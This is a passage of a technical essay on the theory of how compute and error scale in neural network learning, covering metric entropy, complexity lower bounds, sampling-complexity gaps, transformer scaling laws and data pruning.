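for a constant γ > 0. The factor involving D appears because the later terms of u are small. For a fixed D, this is a power of 1/ε. But u has infinitely many terms, so D can increase as ε shrinks. Choosing D so that the bracket equals 1/e turns the bound into e^(γD/r), with D growing as ε^(−1/((1+α)r)). *Operator learning with PCA-Net* (2023) describes this kind of result as the limit of the ordinary curse of dimensionality as d goes to infinity.

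Lanthaler and Stuart then combine the hard targets for different D into one weighted sum, so their bound, unlike many worst-case bounds, applies to a single target at every small enough ε. The bound still doesn't show that any operator of practical interest is this hard.

The exponential bound can be modest at first. With α = 2, r = 1, and, for illustration, c = 1 and δ ignored, it is exp(ε^(−1/3)). That is about 22,000 at an error of 10^(−3), well below (1/ε)², but about 10^43 at 10^(−6). With r = 2, the bound reaches 22,000 only at 10^(−6). Extra derivatives delay the growth, but no finite number of them makes it polynomial.

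*Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows that the difficulty remains for Lipschitz operators even when ε is the average error over inputs rather than the largest error. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds for learning a family of operators together. Both bounds are exponential in a growing function of 1/ε, although the two exponents differ.

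More specific structure can bring the cost back to a power. Lanthaler and Stuart describe several kinds:

- **Holomorphic operators.** These depend on their inputs in the way an analytic function depends on its variables, which is much stronger than having r derivatives.
- **Operators with an efficient numerical method.** A network can imitate the method step by step. If the method's cost is polynomial in 1/ε and the network can imitate each step cheaply, the network's size is polynomial too.
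- **Barron-type operators.** The random-sampling argument behind Barron's theorem extends to infinitely many input variables, giving a rate that doesn't depend on their number.
- **Hamilton–Jacobi equations.** These describe, among other things, moving fronts and optimal control. For a short enough time, the solution follows curves determined by the value and slope of the initial function at their starting points. The network can therefore learn a map between finitely many variables.

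For the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, the paper proves a polynomial bound for a network designed around these curves when the number of spatial dimensions is fixed. No one has a general description of which operators can be approximated efficiently, and Lanthaler and Stuart think one is out of reach for now. But the second case covers many practical problems, because engineers already solve them with methods whose compute grows polynomially.

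### Errors reached in practice

The constructions for smooth targets with few inputs suggest that small networks could be accurate almost to the limit of computer arithmetic, which is about 10^(−16) for numbers near 1 in standard double precision. Ordinary training usually stops far short of this. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, report difficulty getting a network's error below about 10^(−5), even with large networks and long training. In *Interpolating amplitudes* (2024), networks beat other interpolation methods at low and medium precision on four of five known test functions. But as the training data increased, they improved more slowly and then stopped improving, and other methods overtook them at high precision.

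The optimizer explains much of this limit. In *Precision Machine Learning*, Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) found that networks often outperform classical methods on targets with many inputs, because they discover and use modular structure. On targets with few inputs, common optimizers limited the networks' accuracy, and changes to the training procedure brought the loss close to the limit of numerical precision. A curve fitted to the runs without those changes would have described a limit of the training method rather than of the network's ability to represent the target.

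Wang and Lai attribute part of the problem to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow variations before rapid ones. After ordinary training, the remaining error is small and typically oscillates quickly. They train a second network on this error and add its output to the first network's. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) describes the method, which divides the remaining error by its root-mean-square size so that the second network has a target of ordinary size. It also uses cosine units in the first layer, scaled to match the error's dominant frequency. Repeating the process reduced errors on one-dimensional fits to about 10^(−16).

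Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used the method to look for fluid flows whose gradients become infinite in finite time. The flows they sought are unstable, so even a tiny disturbance drives a simulation away from them. They rescaled space and time to turn each flow into a fixed profile, then trained a network to represent the profile by reducing its residual, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equations. They measured accuracy by the largest residual over a dense grid of points. A very small residual can be the starting point for a computer-assisted proof that a true solution lies nearby, but it isn't the distance to that solution.

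Earlier networks of this kind commonly had errors of around 10^(−3). The team made three main changes. They built known symmetries and the behavior far from the origin into the network. They replaced the standard optimizers, Adam and L-BFGS, with a full Gauss–Newton method, which chooses each step using an estimate of how all the parameters interact. This method takes too much computation for most networks, but theirs had only thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. For some solutions, they also trained a second network on the remaining error.

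| System | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (a one-dimensional model) | stable and first unstable | about 10^(−13) |
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos | second unstable | about 10^(−7) |
| Flow through porous material | stable and three unstable | 10^(−11) to 10^(−8) |
| Boussinesq (flow driven by density differences) | stable and three unstable | 10^(−8) to 10^(−7) |

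For the first unstable solution of the one-dimensional model, Gauss–Newton reached a residual of about 10^(−8) within 50,000 steps, which took about three hours on one A100 graphics processor. The second network then reduced the residual by another five orders of magnitude. If compute grew as the 6.5th power of inverse error, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' language model fit, a reduction that large would take about 3 × 10^32 times the compute.

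The comparison shows that an exponent measured on text is a poor guide to a different target, but it doesn't establish a polylogarithmic cost for these equations, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how compute grows with accuracy. They also don't claim to be faster than other solvers. Their harder solutions have larger residuals, partly because sharp gradients make training difficult. A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), normalized these gradients and reached residuals of about 10^(−13) in three settings. It also confirmed a fourth unstable solution for flow through porous material.

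## Counting bits and operations instead of parameters

The formula θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)) needs only three parameters at any accuracy, but the number of digits in them has to grow as the error shrinks.

Suppose the target has values between −1 and 1, and we want the largest error to be at most 0.01. Divide the interval into 100 cells. In the middle of each cell, the target can have any of 100 heights spaced slightly more than 0.02 apart. This gives 100^100, or 10^200, possible lists of heights, and no single approximation is within 0.01 of two of them. The three parameters must therefore have at least 10^200 possible settings, which takes about 200 decimal digits in total. A standard double-precision number holds about 16. With 1,000 cells, the same three parameters need about 2,000 digits.

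Mao and Xu point out that the same trick works for targets with many inputs because, as Kolmogorov and Arnold showed, functions of several variables can be built from functions of one variable. They conclude that parameter count is not a meaningful measure of efficiency, so they count bits instead.

### Metric entropy

The metric entropy of a function class is the smallest number of bits needed to specify any member of the class to within ε. With m bits we can specify 2^m different functions, so m bits are enough if we can choose 2^m functions such that every member of the class is within ε of at least one of them.

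For example, 100 bits are enough to approximate any Lipschitz function with constant 1 that starts at zero on the interval from 0 to 1, with an error ε of at most 0.01. The interval is divided into 100 equal cells, and the approximation is a zigzag that starts at zero and goes up or down by 0.01 in each cell. There are 2^100 such zigzags, so one bit per cell identifies each of them. The zigzag goes up if the function's value at the end of the cell is at or above the zigzag's current height, and down otherwise, which keeps it within 0.01 of the function everywhere.

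Almost all of these bits are necessary. With 99 slightly wider cells, two different zigzags are more than 0.02 apart at the end of the first cell where they differ, so no function is within 0.01 of both. Distinguishing all 2^99 zigzags therefore takes at least 99 bits. For error ε, the metric entropy of this class is about 1/ε. For targets with d inputs and r bounded derivatives, it grows as ε^(−d/r), the same power as the number of parameters in the classical grid constructions.

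Metric entropy is a lower bound on the number of bits any method needs to store an approximation with error at most ε. Any rule that turns m bits into a function can produce at most 2^m functions. If m is below the metric entropy, some target in the class is more than ε away from all of them. The proof requires no continuity assumption, and the rule can be a ReLU network, a cosine formula or a program with any running time. The only condition is that the designer chooses the rule before knowing the target, since otherwise the rule could contain the missing information.

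A low dimension doesn't guarantee a low metric entropy. Locating a point to within 1/4 in each coordinate takes 11 bits on a line of length 1,000 but only 10 bits in a ten-dimensional unit cube.

### Converting parameters to bits

To compare methods, Mao and Xu work out how precisely each one must store its parameters. Their ε is the root-mean-square error. Suppose no parameter is larger than R in size, and changing the parameters by at most δ changes the output by at most S·δ. Storing a parameter with τ bits leaves a rounding error of about R·2^(−τ), which changes the output by up to S·R·2^(−τ). To keep this below ε, each parameter needs about

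τ ≈ log₂(R·S/ε)

bits. For polynomials, R is 1 and S grows no faster than the number of parameters N, so τ grows only as log N. With r/d = 1/2 and 1,000 coefficients, this is about 15 bits each, plus a constant. If N_b is the total number of bits, the error falls as (N_b/log N_b)^(−r/d), while the limit from metric entropy is N_b^(−r/d). Polynomials therefore match the limit up to a logarithmic factor.

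Networks with one hidden layer also match this limit, up to logarithmic factors, for targets that are limits of scaled averages of ReLU units, which is one version of Barron's class. With eleven inputs, the limit on the error is N_b^(−7/11), so halving the error takes about three times as many bits. The limit is the same for targets with seven bounded derivatives. Mao and Xu show that, for those targets, a network can come within a logarithmic factor of the limit even if the designer fixes the hidden weights in advance and adjusts only the output weights. Finding the output weights is then a linear problem.

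For a much smoother class, also defined by a Fourier norm, the guaranteed error falls more slowly than the lower bound. With eleven inputs, the guaranteed error falls as N_b^(−2), up to logarithmic factors, and the lower bound falls as about N_b^(−2.7). Mao and Xu think a better construction may exist.

Very deep ReLU networks appear to beat the classical rate. With a fixed width and a depth proportional to N, their error falls as N^(−2r/d) instead of N^(−r/d). But a small change to a weight in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, since each layer can multiply it by roughly the layer's width times its largest weight. The construction allows weights as large as 2^(cN) for some constant c. Over about N layers, the change can grow by a factor of 2^(cN²) or so, and Mao and Xu therefore allow about N² bits for each parameter. The total is N³ bits, so the guaranteed error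 is

N^(−2r/d) = N_b^(−2r/(3d))

This falls more slowly than the limit of N_b^(−r/d). The table shows the effect of halving the error for a target with ten inputs and five bounded derivatives.

| Method | Increase in parameters | Increase in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 times | slightly over 4 times |
| Very deep ReLU networks | 2 times | 8 times (guaranteed to be enough) |
| Best possible | no general limit | 4 times |

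The figure of 8 is only an upper bound. Mao and Xu remark that their limit on the weights may not be sharp, and that a more careful construction might need fewer bits. Deep networks may therefore be as efficient in bits as polynomials, but for the worst target the number of bits must still grow at least as ε^(−d/r). If every weight is stored in 16 bits, the network has 16N bits in total, so N must grow at least this fast too, and the faster rate in parameters can't be achieved at any depth.

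### Storage and running compute

Even when a lower bound forces a model to store many bits, running the model can take few operations. A table for a Lipschitz function of ten inputs has 10^10 entries at ε = 0.1, but answering a query requires reading only one. The program rounds the ten inputs, combines them into an address of about 34 bits, and reads the entry there. Halving ε multiplies the number of entries by 1,024 but makes the address only ten bits longer. For d inputs, storage grows as ε^(−d), while the operations per query grow roughly as d·log(1/ε), not counting the time that signals take to cross a larger memory.

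A dense network doesn't have this advantage because it uses every weight for every input. If it stores each weight in 16 bits, then for the hardest target in the class it must do at least one multiplication per input for every 16 bits of metric entropy. The bound on storage is then also a bound on the compute needed to run the network, but only for dense networks.

Mixture-of-experts models fall between a table and a dense network. A router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. With 64 experts and two active for each token, the model stores 32 times as many expert parameters as it uses for each token. If the active fraction stays fixed as the model grows, routing changes only the constant factor in the running compute. The exponent falls only if the active fraction keeps shrinking as ε does.

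A short description can also take a lot of computation to use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing capacity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The rules of a board game are short, and in principle exhaustive search can find perfect play from them. AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games, instead uses a large network. The network takes far more bits to describe than the rules, but choosing a good move with it takes far fewer operations than exhaustive search.

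Pseudorandom generators, which cryptographers conjecture exist, are a more extreme case. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from a truly random one. With a 256-bit seed, an observer with unlimited compute could try all 2^256 seeds, find the right one and predict every later bit. An observer with a realistic amount of compute would do almost no better than guessing. Extra compute would barely reduce the error over a huge range, so the error would not follow a power law even though the string has a short description.

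Building an approximation is different from running it, because someone has to write the bits. A computer that writes 64 bits at a time needs at least one operation for every 64 bits of metric entropy. For the worst target with d inputs and r bounded derivatives, the compute needed to build the approximation is therefore at least

C(ε) ≥ c·ε^(−d/r)

for some constant c > 0. This is a proven lower bound of the form that the scaling argument assumes, and it holds for every method of building a stored approximation. But it concerns only the worst target, and it can be very weak. Writing out Chinchilla's 70 billion weights takes about 7 × 10^10 operations, whereas training them took 5.9 × 10^23, or about eight trillion times as many.

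### Lower bounds on operations

Metric entropy shows that a class contains hard targets, but it doesn't identify one. Proving that a particular problem takes many operations is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every sequence of steps. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds. Researchers relied on hardness assumptions instead.

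This is still true of general computation on bits, but there has been major progress on arithmetic circuits, which can only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Bill Gasarch's blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the progress on matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. By August 2026 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and in October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25. In November OpenAI proved that an arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, so the exponent can't go any lower for such circuits. That month Anthropic and OpenAI also both proved VP ≠ VNP, the arithmetic counterpart of P ≠ NP, so certain polynomials have no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size.

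The new upper bound for matrix multiplication affects the scaling formula directly. Training a transformer consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and C ≈ 6ND assumes the schoolbook method. Suppose the number of layers is fixed, so that their width w grows as √N. Multiplying a w × w weight matrix by the data for w tokens then takes about w^2.25 operations instead of w³. The compute per token grows as w^1.25, or N^0.625, instead of N. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the cost exponent falls from 6.5 to

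0.625/α + 1/β ≈ 5.4

The networks, the data and the loss would all be the same, apart from rounding. In practice, matrix multiplication algorithms with very low exponents are usually "galactic", meaning they save operations only on matrices too large for any real computer. But the example shows that even the exponent for training a fixed family of networks is not a lower bound on compute.

The new lower bounds don't establish a power law in 1/ε either. They concern exact results, and a neural network needs only approximate ones. Arithmetic circuits also can't compare numbers or look up table entries, which ordinary programs do routinely. Gasarch reports that no one has proved the matrix multiplication bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits. Most people expect it to hold there but expect a proof to take a long time.

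### Attention and the refuted hypothesis

Researchers have no general method for proving lower bounds, so they have often proved conditional ones. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved one for attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The standard method computes attention exactly in about n² operations for n tokens, because it compares every token with every other. Alman and Song studied how quickly an algorithm could compute a close approximation.

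How fast an algorithm can approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in the comparisons. If they stay well below √(log n), an algorithm can do it in nearly linear time. If they can be as large as a constant times √(log n), Alman and Song showed that, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), no algorithm can do it in n^(2−δ) operations for any fixed δ > 0.

SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to v variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with k alternatives. It held that for every δ > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−δ)v) steps. The link to problems about pairs, such as attention, comes from splitting the variables in half:

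1. List all 2^(v/2) assignments for each half.
2. Turn each assignment into a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Look for a vector from each list such that no clause has a 1 in both. Together, these two assignments satisfy every clause.

The last step uses the orthogonal vectors problem. For lists of length n = 2^(v/2), checking every pair of vectors takes about n² comparisons. A method that took n^(2−δ) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−δ/2)v) steps, which would contradict SETH. Further reductions connect problems of this kind to attention.

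In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted SETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's k-SAT algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to a power proportional to v·log log v/√(log v), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of v. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate algorithm that also counts the solutions. A simpler refutation followed within a month, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

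Alman and Song's fast algorithm for small entries is unaffected, since it never depended on SETH. Their reduction is also still valid, so a fast approximation for large entries would give a fast algorithm for the problem they started from. But that would no longer contradict anything we know about k-SAT. The lower bound has therefore lost its support, though refuting SETH doesn't disprove it. As Fortnow notes, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The reduction goes only from k-SAT to orthogonal vectors, so a faster algorithm for k-SAT doesn't automatically give one for orthogonal vectors or attention.

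The assumption is hard to replace. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests a weaker hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(v^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. This would not restore the attention bound, because a fast orthogonal vectors algorithm wouldn't contradict it. Such an algorithm gives only a 2^((1−δ/2)v) method for k-SAT, which is slower than 2^(v^c) for large v. Researchers could instead assume directly that orthogonal vectors takes nearly n² steps, but two similar assumptions failed in the same month. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, which asks whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and one that takes about n^2.9995 steps for finding all the shortest paths in a network. Long-standing conjectures held that these exponents couldn't go below 2 and 3. Ignoring constants, the 3SUM algorithm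 saves only about 1 percent of the steps on a list of a million numbers.

The theorem is about how compute grows with the number of tokens, for the hardest inputs to one component of a transformer. A different architecture could avoid that component. So even if SETH had been true, the theorem would not have given a lower bound on the compute needed to reach a given test loss.

The refutation of SETH has no direct practical effect either. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

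## The cost of finding the network by training

Yarotsky derived the weights of his network for x² from a formula, so he did not have to train it. Someone who has only examples of a target has to search for the weights. Even a network with 100 weights of 16 bits each has 2^1600, or more than 10^481, possible settings, so a proof that one of them is accurate gives no useful limit on the compute needed to find it. Training is practical because gradients show which way to adjust the weights. The compute required depends on how many examples the learner needs and how much work it does on each.

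### Gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent

Bottou and Bousquet worked out how long training takes for models that are linear in their N parameters. They kept the family of models fixed, so ε here includes only estimation and optimization error. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all n examples before each step. Stochastic gradient descent takes a step after each randomly chosen example, and its steps shrink over time. Second-order versions also use the curvature of the loss. All the entries are upper bounds, up to constant factors.

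| Method | Operations per step | Steps to come within ρ of the best fit | Operations to reach excess error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nN | κ·log(1/ρ) | N²κ·ε^(−1/a)·log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order gradient descent | N² + nN | log log(1/ρ) | N²·ε^(−1/a)·log(1/ε)·log log(1/ε) |
| Stochastic gradient descent | N | νκ²/ρ | Nνκ²/ε |
| Second-order stochastic gradient descent | N² | ν/ρ | N²ν/ε |

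The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss around the best fit, and ν measures the noise in the gradients. The estimation error falls as (N/n)^a, up to a logarithmic factor, where a is between 1/2 and 1.

Stochastic gradient descent takes less compute than ordinary gradient descent to reach a small error on new data, although it is slower to find the best fit to a fixed sample. Getting ten times closer to that fit takes ten times as many stochastic steps, but only a fixed number of extra steps with ordinary gradient descent. However, ordinary gradient descent has to read all the examples at every step, and it needs about N·ε^(−1/a) of them to reach a small error ε on new data. A stochastic step takes about N operations regardless of the size of the data set. With a = 1/2, halving ε takes slightly more than four times the compute with ordinary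 gradient descent and twice the compute with stochastic gradient descent.

Bottou and Bousquet trained a linear classifier on 781,265 news articles. SVMLight, an established program, took 23,642 seconds to reach a test error of 6.02 percent. With the same model and data, stochastic gradient descent reached the same error in 1.4 seconds, about 1/17,000 of the time.

These bounds assume a convex problem with a single best fit and a finite κ. If the stochastic bound applied to transformers with κ and ν fixed, Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 would make compute grow as ε^(−1/0.34)·ε^(−1), an exponent of about 3.9. Their fit gives 6.5, so the assumptions evidently fail for language models trained in the usual way.

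### The theory-to-practice gap

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, asked how many examples a learner needs when the only assumption about the target is that small networks can approximate it. They consider functions of d inputs that, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights can match to within n^(−s), with limits on the size of the weights and the number of layers. The learner receives the target's exact values at m points, which it can fix in advance or draw at random, and can do any computation on those values.

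The table gives the growth for the worst target in the class with ten inputs, s = 10, at most ten layers and weights no larger than 1.

| Resource | Growth | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | ε^(−0.1) | 1.07 times |
| Examples, for root-mean-square error | between ε^(−1.8) and ε^(−2.2) | 3.4 to 4.6 times |
| Examples, for the largest error | ε^(−15) | about 33,000 times |

For the largest error, the exponent is d·(1 + h/s), where h is half the maximum number of layers, rounded down. The exponent never falls below d, however large s is. Reading an example takes at least one operation, so compute has to grow at least as fast as the number of examples. This gives a proven lower bound on compute of the form c·ε^(−p) for every algorithm that learns from such examples, including stochastic gradient descent.

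In 2025 Grohs and colleagues gave a short proof that also improved the bound for root-mean-square error:

1. Take any m sample points in the d-dimensional unit cube. Choose a smaller cube with sides of length ½·m^(−1/d) and a random center. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−d), it contains none of the sample points. With ten inputs and a million examples, its sides are about 1/8 long, and it is empty at least 99.9 percent of the time.
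2. Let the target be a bump inside this cube, pointing up or down at random, and zero everywhere else. A small network can compute the bump if it is not too tall for its width.
3. If the cube is empty, all m examples have the value zero. The learner therefore gives the same answer whether the bump points up or down.
4. For at least one of the two directions, the largest error is at least the height of the bump.

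When s is large, the permitted height is nearly proportional to the width, so it is about m^(−1/d). Setting this height equal to ε gives m ≈ ε^(−d). Deeper networks can produce taller bumps of the same width with few weights, so allowing more layers raises the exponent. With no limit on depth, the number of examples needed to keep the largest error below ε grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

A bump that fills only about 1/m of the volume has much less effect on the root-mean-square error. In 2021 Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that this error requires at least about ε^(−2/3) examples, whatever s is. The 2025 proof raised the 2/3 to 2d/(d + 2), which is 1.67 for ten inputs and approaches 2 as d grows. For large s, some method needs only slightly more examples than the ε^(−2) of Monte Carlo simulation. That result covers only the number of examples, so the method might still take an impractical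 amount of computation.

The hidden bump takes very few bits to describe. A learner that could repeatedly ask which half of the remaining input space contains it would locate it among a million cells after about 20 answers. But values at individual points almost never give any information about it. The bound therefore depends on the kind of information the learner receives, and it may not hold for a learner that is given, for example, the equation that the target satisfies.

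The number of examples needed also depends on what the learner knows in advance. Small networks can easily approximate (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²)/20, but a learner that knows only this about the target cannot rule out a bump between its examples. If the learner knows instead that the target is a quadratic polynomial, it can find all the coefficients exactly from 66 well-chosen examples. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that the gap disappears for targets with r bounded derivatives, because the number of examples and the number of coefficients both grow as ε^(−d/r). Bounding the derivatives limits the height of a narrow bump much more strictly than requiring a small network does.

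For operators, which take whole functions as inputs, Grohs and colleagues proved that reaching a root-mean-square error of ε requires at least about ε^(−2) examples in the worst case. If the error must be at most ε for every input function in certain compact sets, no number of examples that grows as a power of 1/ε is enough. Both results hold however quickly the error falls with the number of weights, and they cover Deep Operator Networks and Fourier neural operators, two of the main architectures for learning operators.

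### A two-stage law for transformers

These sampling bounds allow a learner to use any method. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, instead analyzed gradient training of multi-layer transformers. The model learns to predict a sequence of vectors from noisy examples, and ε is its excess squared error. With n training sequences and noise of variance ξ², the error is at most about

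exp(−b·ξ²C/n^7) + ξ²/n

up to constant factors, where b depends on the network and the length of the sequences. At first, the error falls exponentially with compute C. Once C exceeds about n^7/ξ², times a logarithm, the term ξ²/n dominates and further training on the same data gives almost no improvement. If the data set grows just fast enough to stay at this threshold, n is about (ξ²C)^(1/7), and the error falls as C^(−1/7). The cost exponent is then 7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times the compute.

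The law that *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits to language model training also has separate regimes, in which compute, data or model size limits the loss.

The exponent 7 comes from three requirements in Yang's proof. Model size has to grow as n³ to keep the weights near their random starting values. Training time also has to grow as n³, and each unit of training time requires processing a fixed share of the n examples. Multiplying n³, n³ and n gives n⁷. For a million sequences, the model would need about 10¹⁸ parameters, ignoring constants. Chinchilla, by comparison, had one parameter for every 20 tokens.

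The proof relies on keeping the weights near their starting values, which makes the network behave almost like a linear model. But this also prevents the network from learning new internal features, which real transformers do learn. Yang notes that training that moves the weights further may have a better exponent.

The paper also proves two lower bounds. The first applies to every method that learns from n noisy examples. It uses two targets so similar that the noise hides the difference between them, so any method has an error of at least about ξ²/n on one of them. The second applies to first-order methods, which use only gradients, while the weights stay near their starting values. It shows that the early exponential fall in error can't be much faster than the upper bound guarantees. The exponents in this bound and the upper bound differ by a factor of √κ, where κ is again a condition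 number.

Yang describes the C^(−1/7) law as tight up to constants and logarithms, but this holds only for the model sizes and training times in the proof. The bound for all methods shows only that a learner needs about ξ²/ε examples, so compute must grow at least as 1/ε, an exponent of 1 rather than 7. A method that did a fixed amount of work on each example could in principle achieve that exponent.

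The experiments support the general shape of the law but not the number 7. In one run of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, an exponential fitted the early part of the loss curve, and a power law fitted the later part with an exponent of −0.087, compared with −0.143 in the theory. Training minimized cross-entropy rather than squared error, and Yang withdraws any quantitative claim about the exponent or the point where the stages meet.

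The theory also predicts that more data will stop helping if the noise variance grows in proportion to the size of the data set. To test this, Yang trained a 410-million-parameter model on four equal portions of text, replacing 5, 20, 50 and 95 percent of the tokens in successive portions with a mask symbol. Training on all four portions instead of one raised the loss from 3.98 to 4.06 nats. With clean text, the same change lowered the loss from 2.81 to 2.69 nats.

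### Choosing the examples

Better-chosen data can also make the error fall faster than a power law. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied a perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum, trained on another perceptron's labels. With n random examples, the error falls as 1/n, because each new example is less likely to add information. The most informative examples are the hard ones, close to the boundary between the two labels.

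If the learner always keeps the same fraction of a growing pool, the error falls exponentially at first and then as 1/n again. If it keeps a shrinking fraction as the pool grows, each example kept still adds about the same amount of information, so the error falls at least exponentially in the number of examples kept.

This requires a perfect ranking of the examples, which in the model means that the perceptron doing the ranking already agrees with the target. If the two weight vectors are 10 degrees apart, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool gives no further improvement, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

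In experiments with image classifiers, Sorscher and colleagues saw error fall faster than a power law on three data sets. On the largest, ImageNet, only about 20 percent of the images could be discarded without losing accuracy, even with the best rankings. Networks trained on the selected images often did better with as many training steps as the full data set would have used than with fewer, which reduces the saving in compute.

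An exponential law in the number of examples kept doesn't imply an exponential law in compute, because someone has to produce and examine the rest of the pool. Suppose the target is a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a random point labeled as above or below it. The two points closest to the threshold, one on each side, contain all the information a pool of P examples gives about its position. Training on those two points gives an error ε of about 1/P. But finding them in an unsorted pool requires looking at all P points, so total compute still grows as 1/ε.

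Selection can still lower the exponent if examining an example takes much less compute than training on it. In the best case, a small ranking model of fixed size would select a training set that gave the same loss as the whole pool but whose token count grew only logarithmically with the size of the pool. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the pool would grow as ε^(−3.6) and the trained model as ε^(−2.9). Ranking the pool would then take most of the compute, and the compute exponent would fall from 6.5 to about 3.6. The results for imperfect rankings suggest that a fixed ranking model could not keep selecting this well indefinitely.

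Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, later studied methods that score each example and keep the best-scoring ones. Most of these methods do worse than random selection when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. The selected examples follow a different distribution from the original data, so the model that fits them best may not be the best model for the original task. In that case, some of the error remains even with an unlimited pool. Replacing a tenth of the selection with random examples helped in small tests, but Ayed and Hayou don't claim that this beats the power law.

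The two results are compatible. In the perceptron model, the labels have no noise and the learner can represent the target exactly, so the target is a best fit to any subset of the data. With noisy labels or a learner that can't represent the target exactly, the choice of subset can change the best fit.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derived the test error of a linear classifier for different amounts of data and levels of label quality. Keeping a small set of hard examples was best in only one of their four test cases, where data were plentiful and the labels were good. Using all the data was best in the other three.

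Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain conflicting results from training a 32-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. On a competition test, training on 1,000 selected examples gave 56.7 percent, while training on the full set of 59,000 they were selected from gave 53.3 percent. On the hardest questions, 1,000 examples gave 28.4 percent and a million gave 64.9 percent. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the original model was already strong on most questions but weak on the hardest. This is plausible, although the numbers come from separate studies that used different training data. The results with small training sets also depended on a model whose pretraining had already used a great deal of compute.

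A learner that can generate its own examples doesn't have to search a fixed pool for them. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports that, on a 100-class version of ImageNet, training on images generated to be informative matched the accuracy of training on ordinary synthetic images while using 7.5 times fewer. The mix of training data can also change how developers should divide compute between model size and data size. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), changing the mix of particle physics data shifted the best allocation from growing both about equally to strongly favoring data.

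### Hardness of learning

Some learning problems are hard even when the learner has enough examples. In 1988 Stephen Judd showed that deciding whether a given network can reproduce a list of examples is NP-complete. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved the same for a network of only three threshold units, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in polynomial time. But NP-completeness doesn't imply that a problem takes exponential time. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, and the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 solve it in subexponential time.

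We can infer little about the exponent p from these results, because they concern how compute grows with the number of inputs and examples rather than with 1/ε. The hard cases are also artificial lists of examples, built to encode other difficult problems. And the learner has to find weights for one particular small network, whereas in practice people can train a larger one, which is often easier.

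Statistical-query bounds apply even if the learner can use a network of any size. In the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, the learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query averages over the data, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with large batches and some noise fits this model, because each gradient is an average over the batch.

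The standard hard target is parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the output shows whether an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. A small network can compute any parity, but there are 2^d possible subsets, and any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. As a result, a single query with tolerance τ can distinguish at most about 1/τ² of the parities from random labels, and the learner needs at least about 2^d·τ² queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, that is about 10^18 queries.

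A learner that uses individual examples can do far better. Each noiseless example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 100 unknowns, which takes about a million operations. The statistical-query bound therefore limits only one kind of method and doesn't set the compute needed to learn the target.

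Parity also doesn't produce a power law. The error stays near 50 percent until the learner identifies the subset, then drops to zero. The difficulty of learning parity depends on d, and no value of p describes it.

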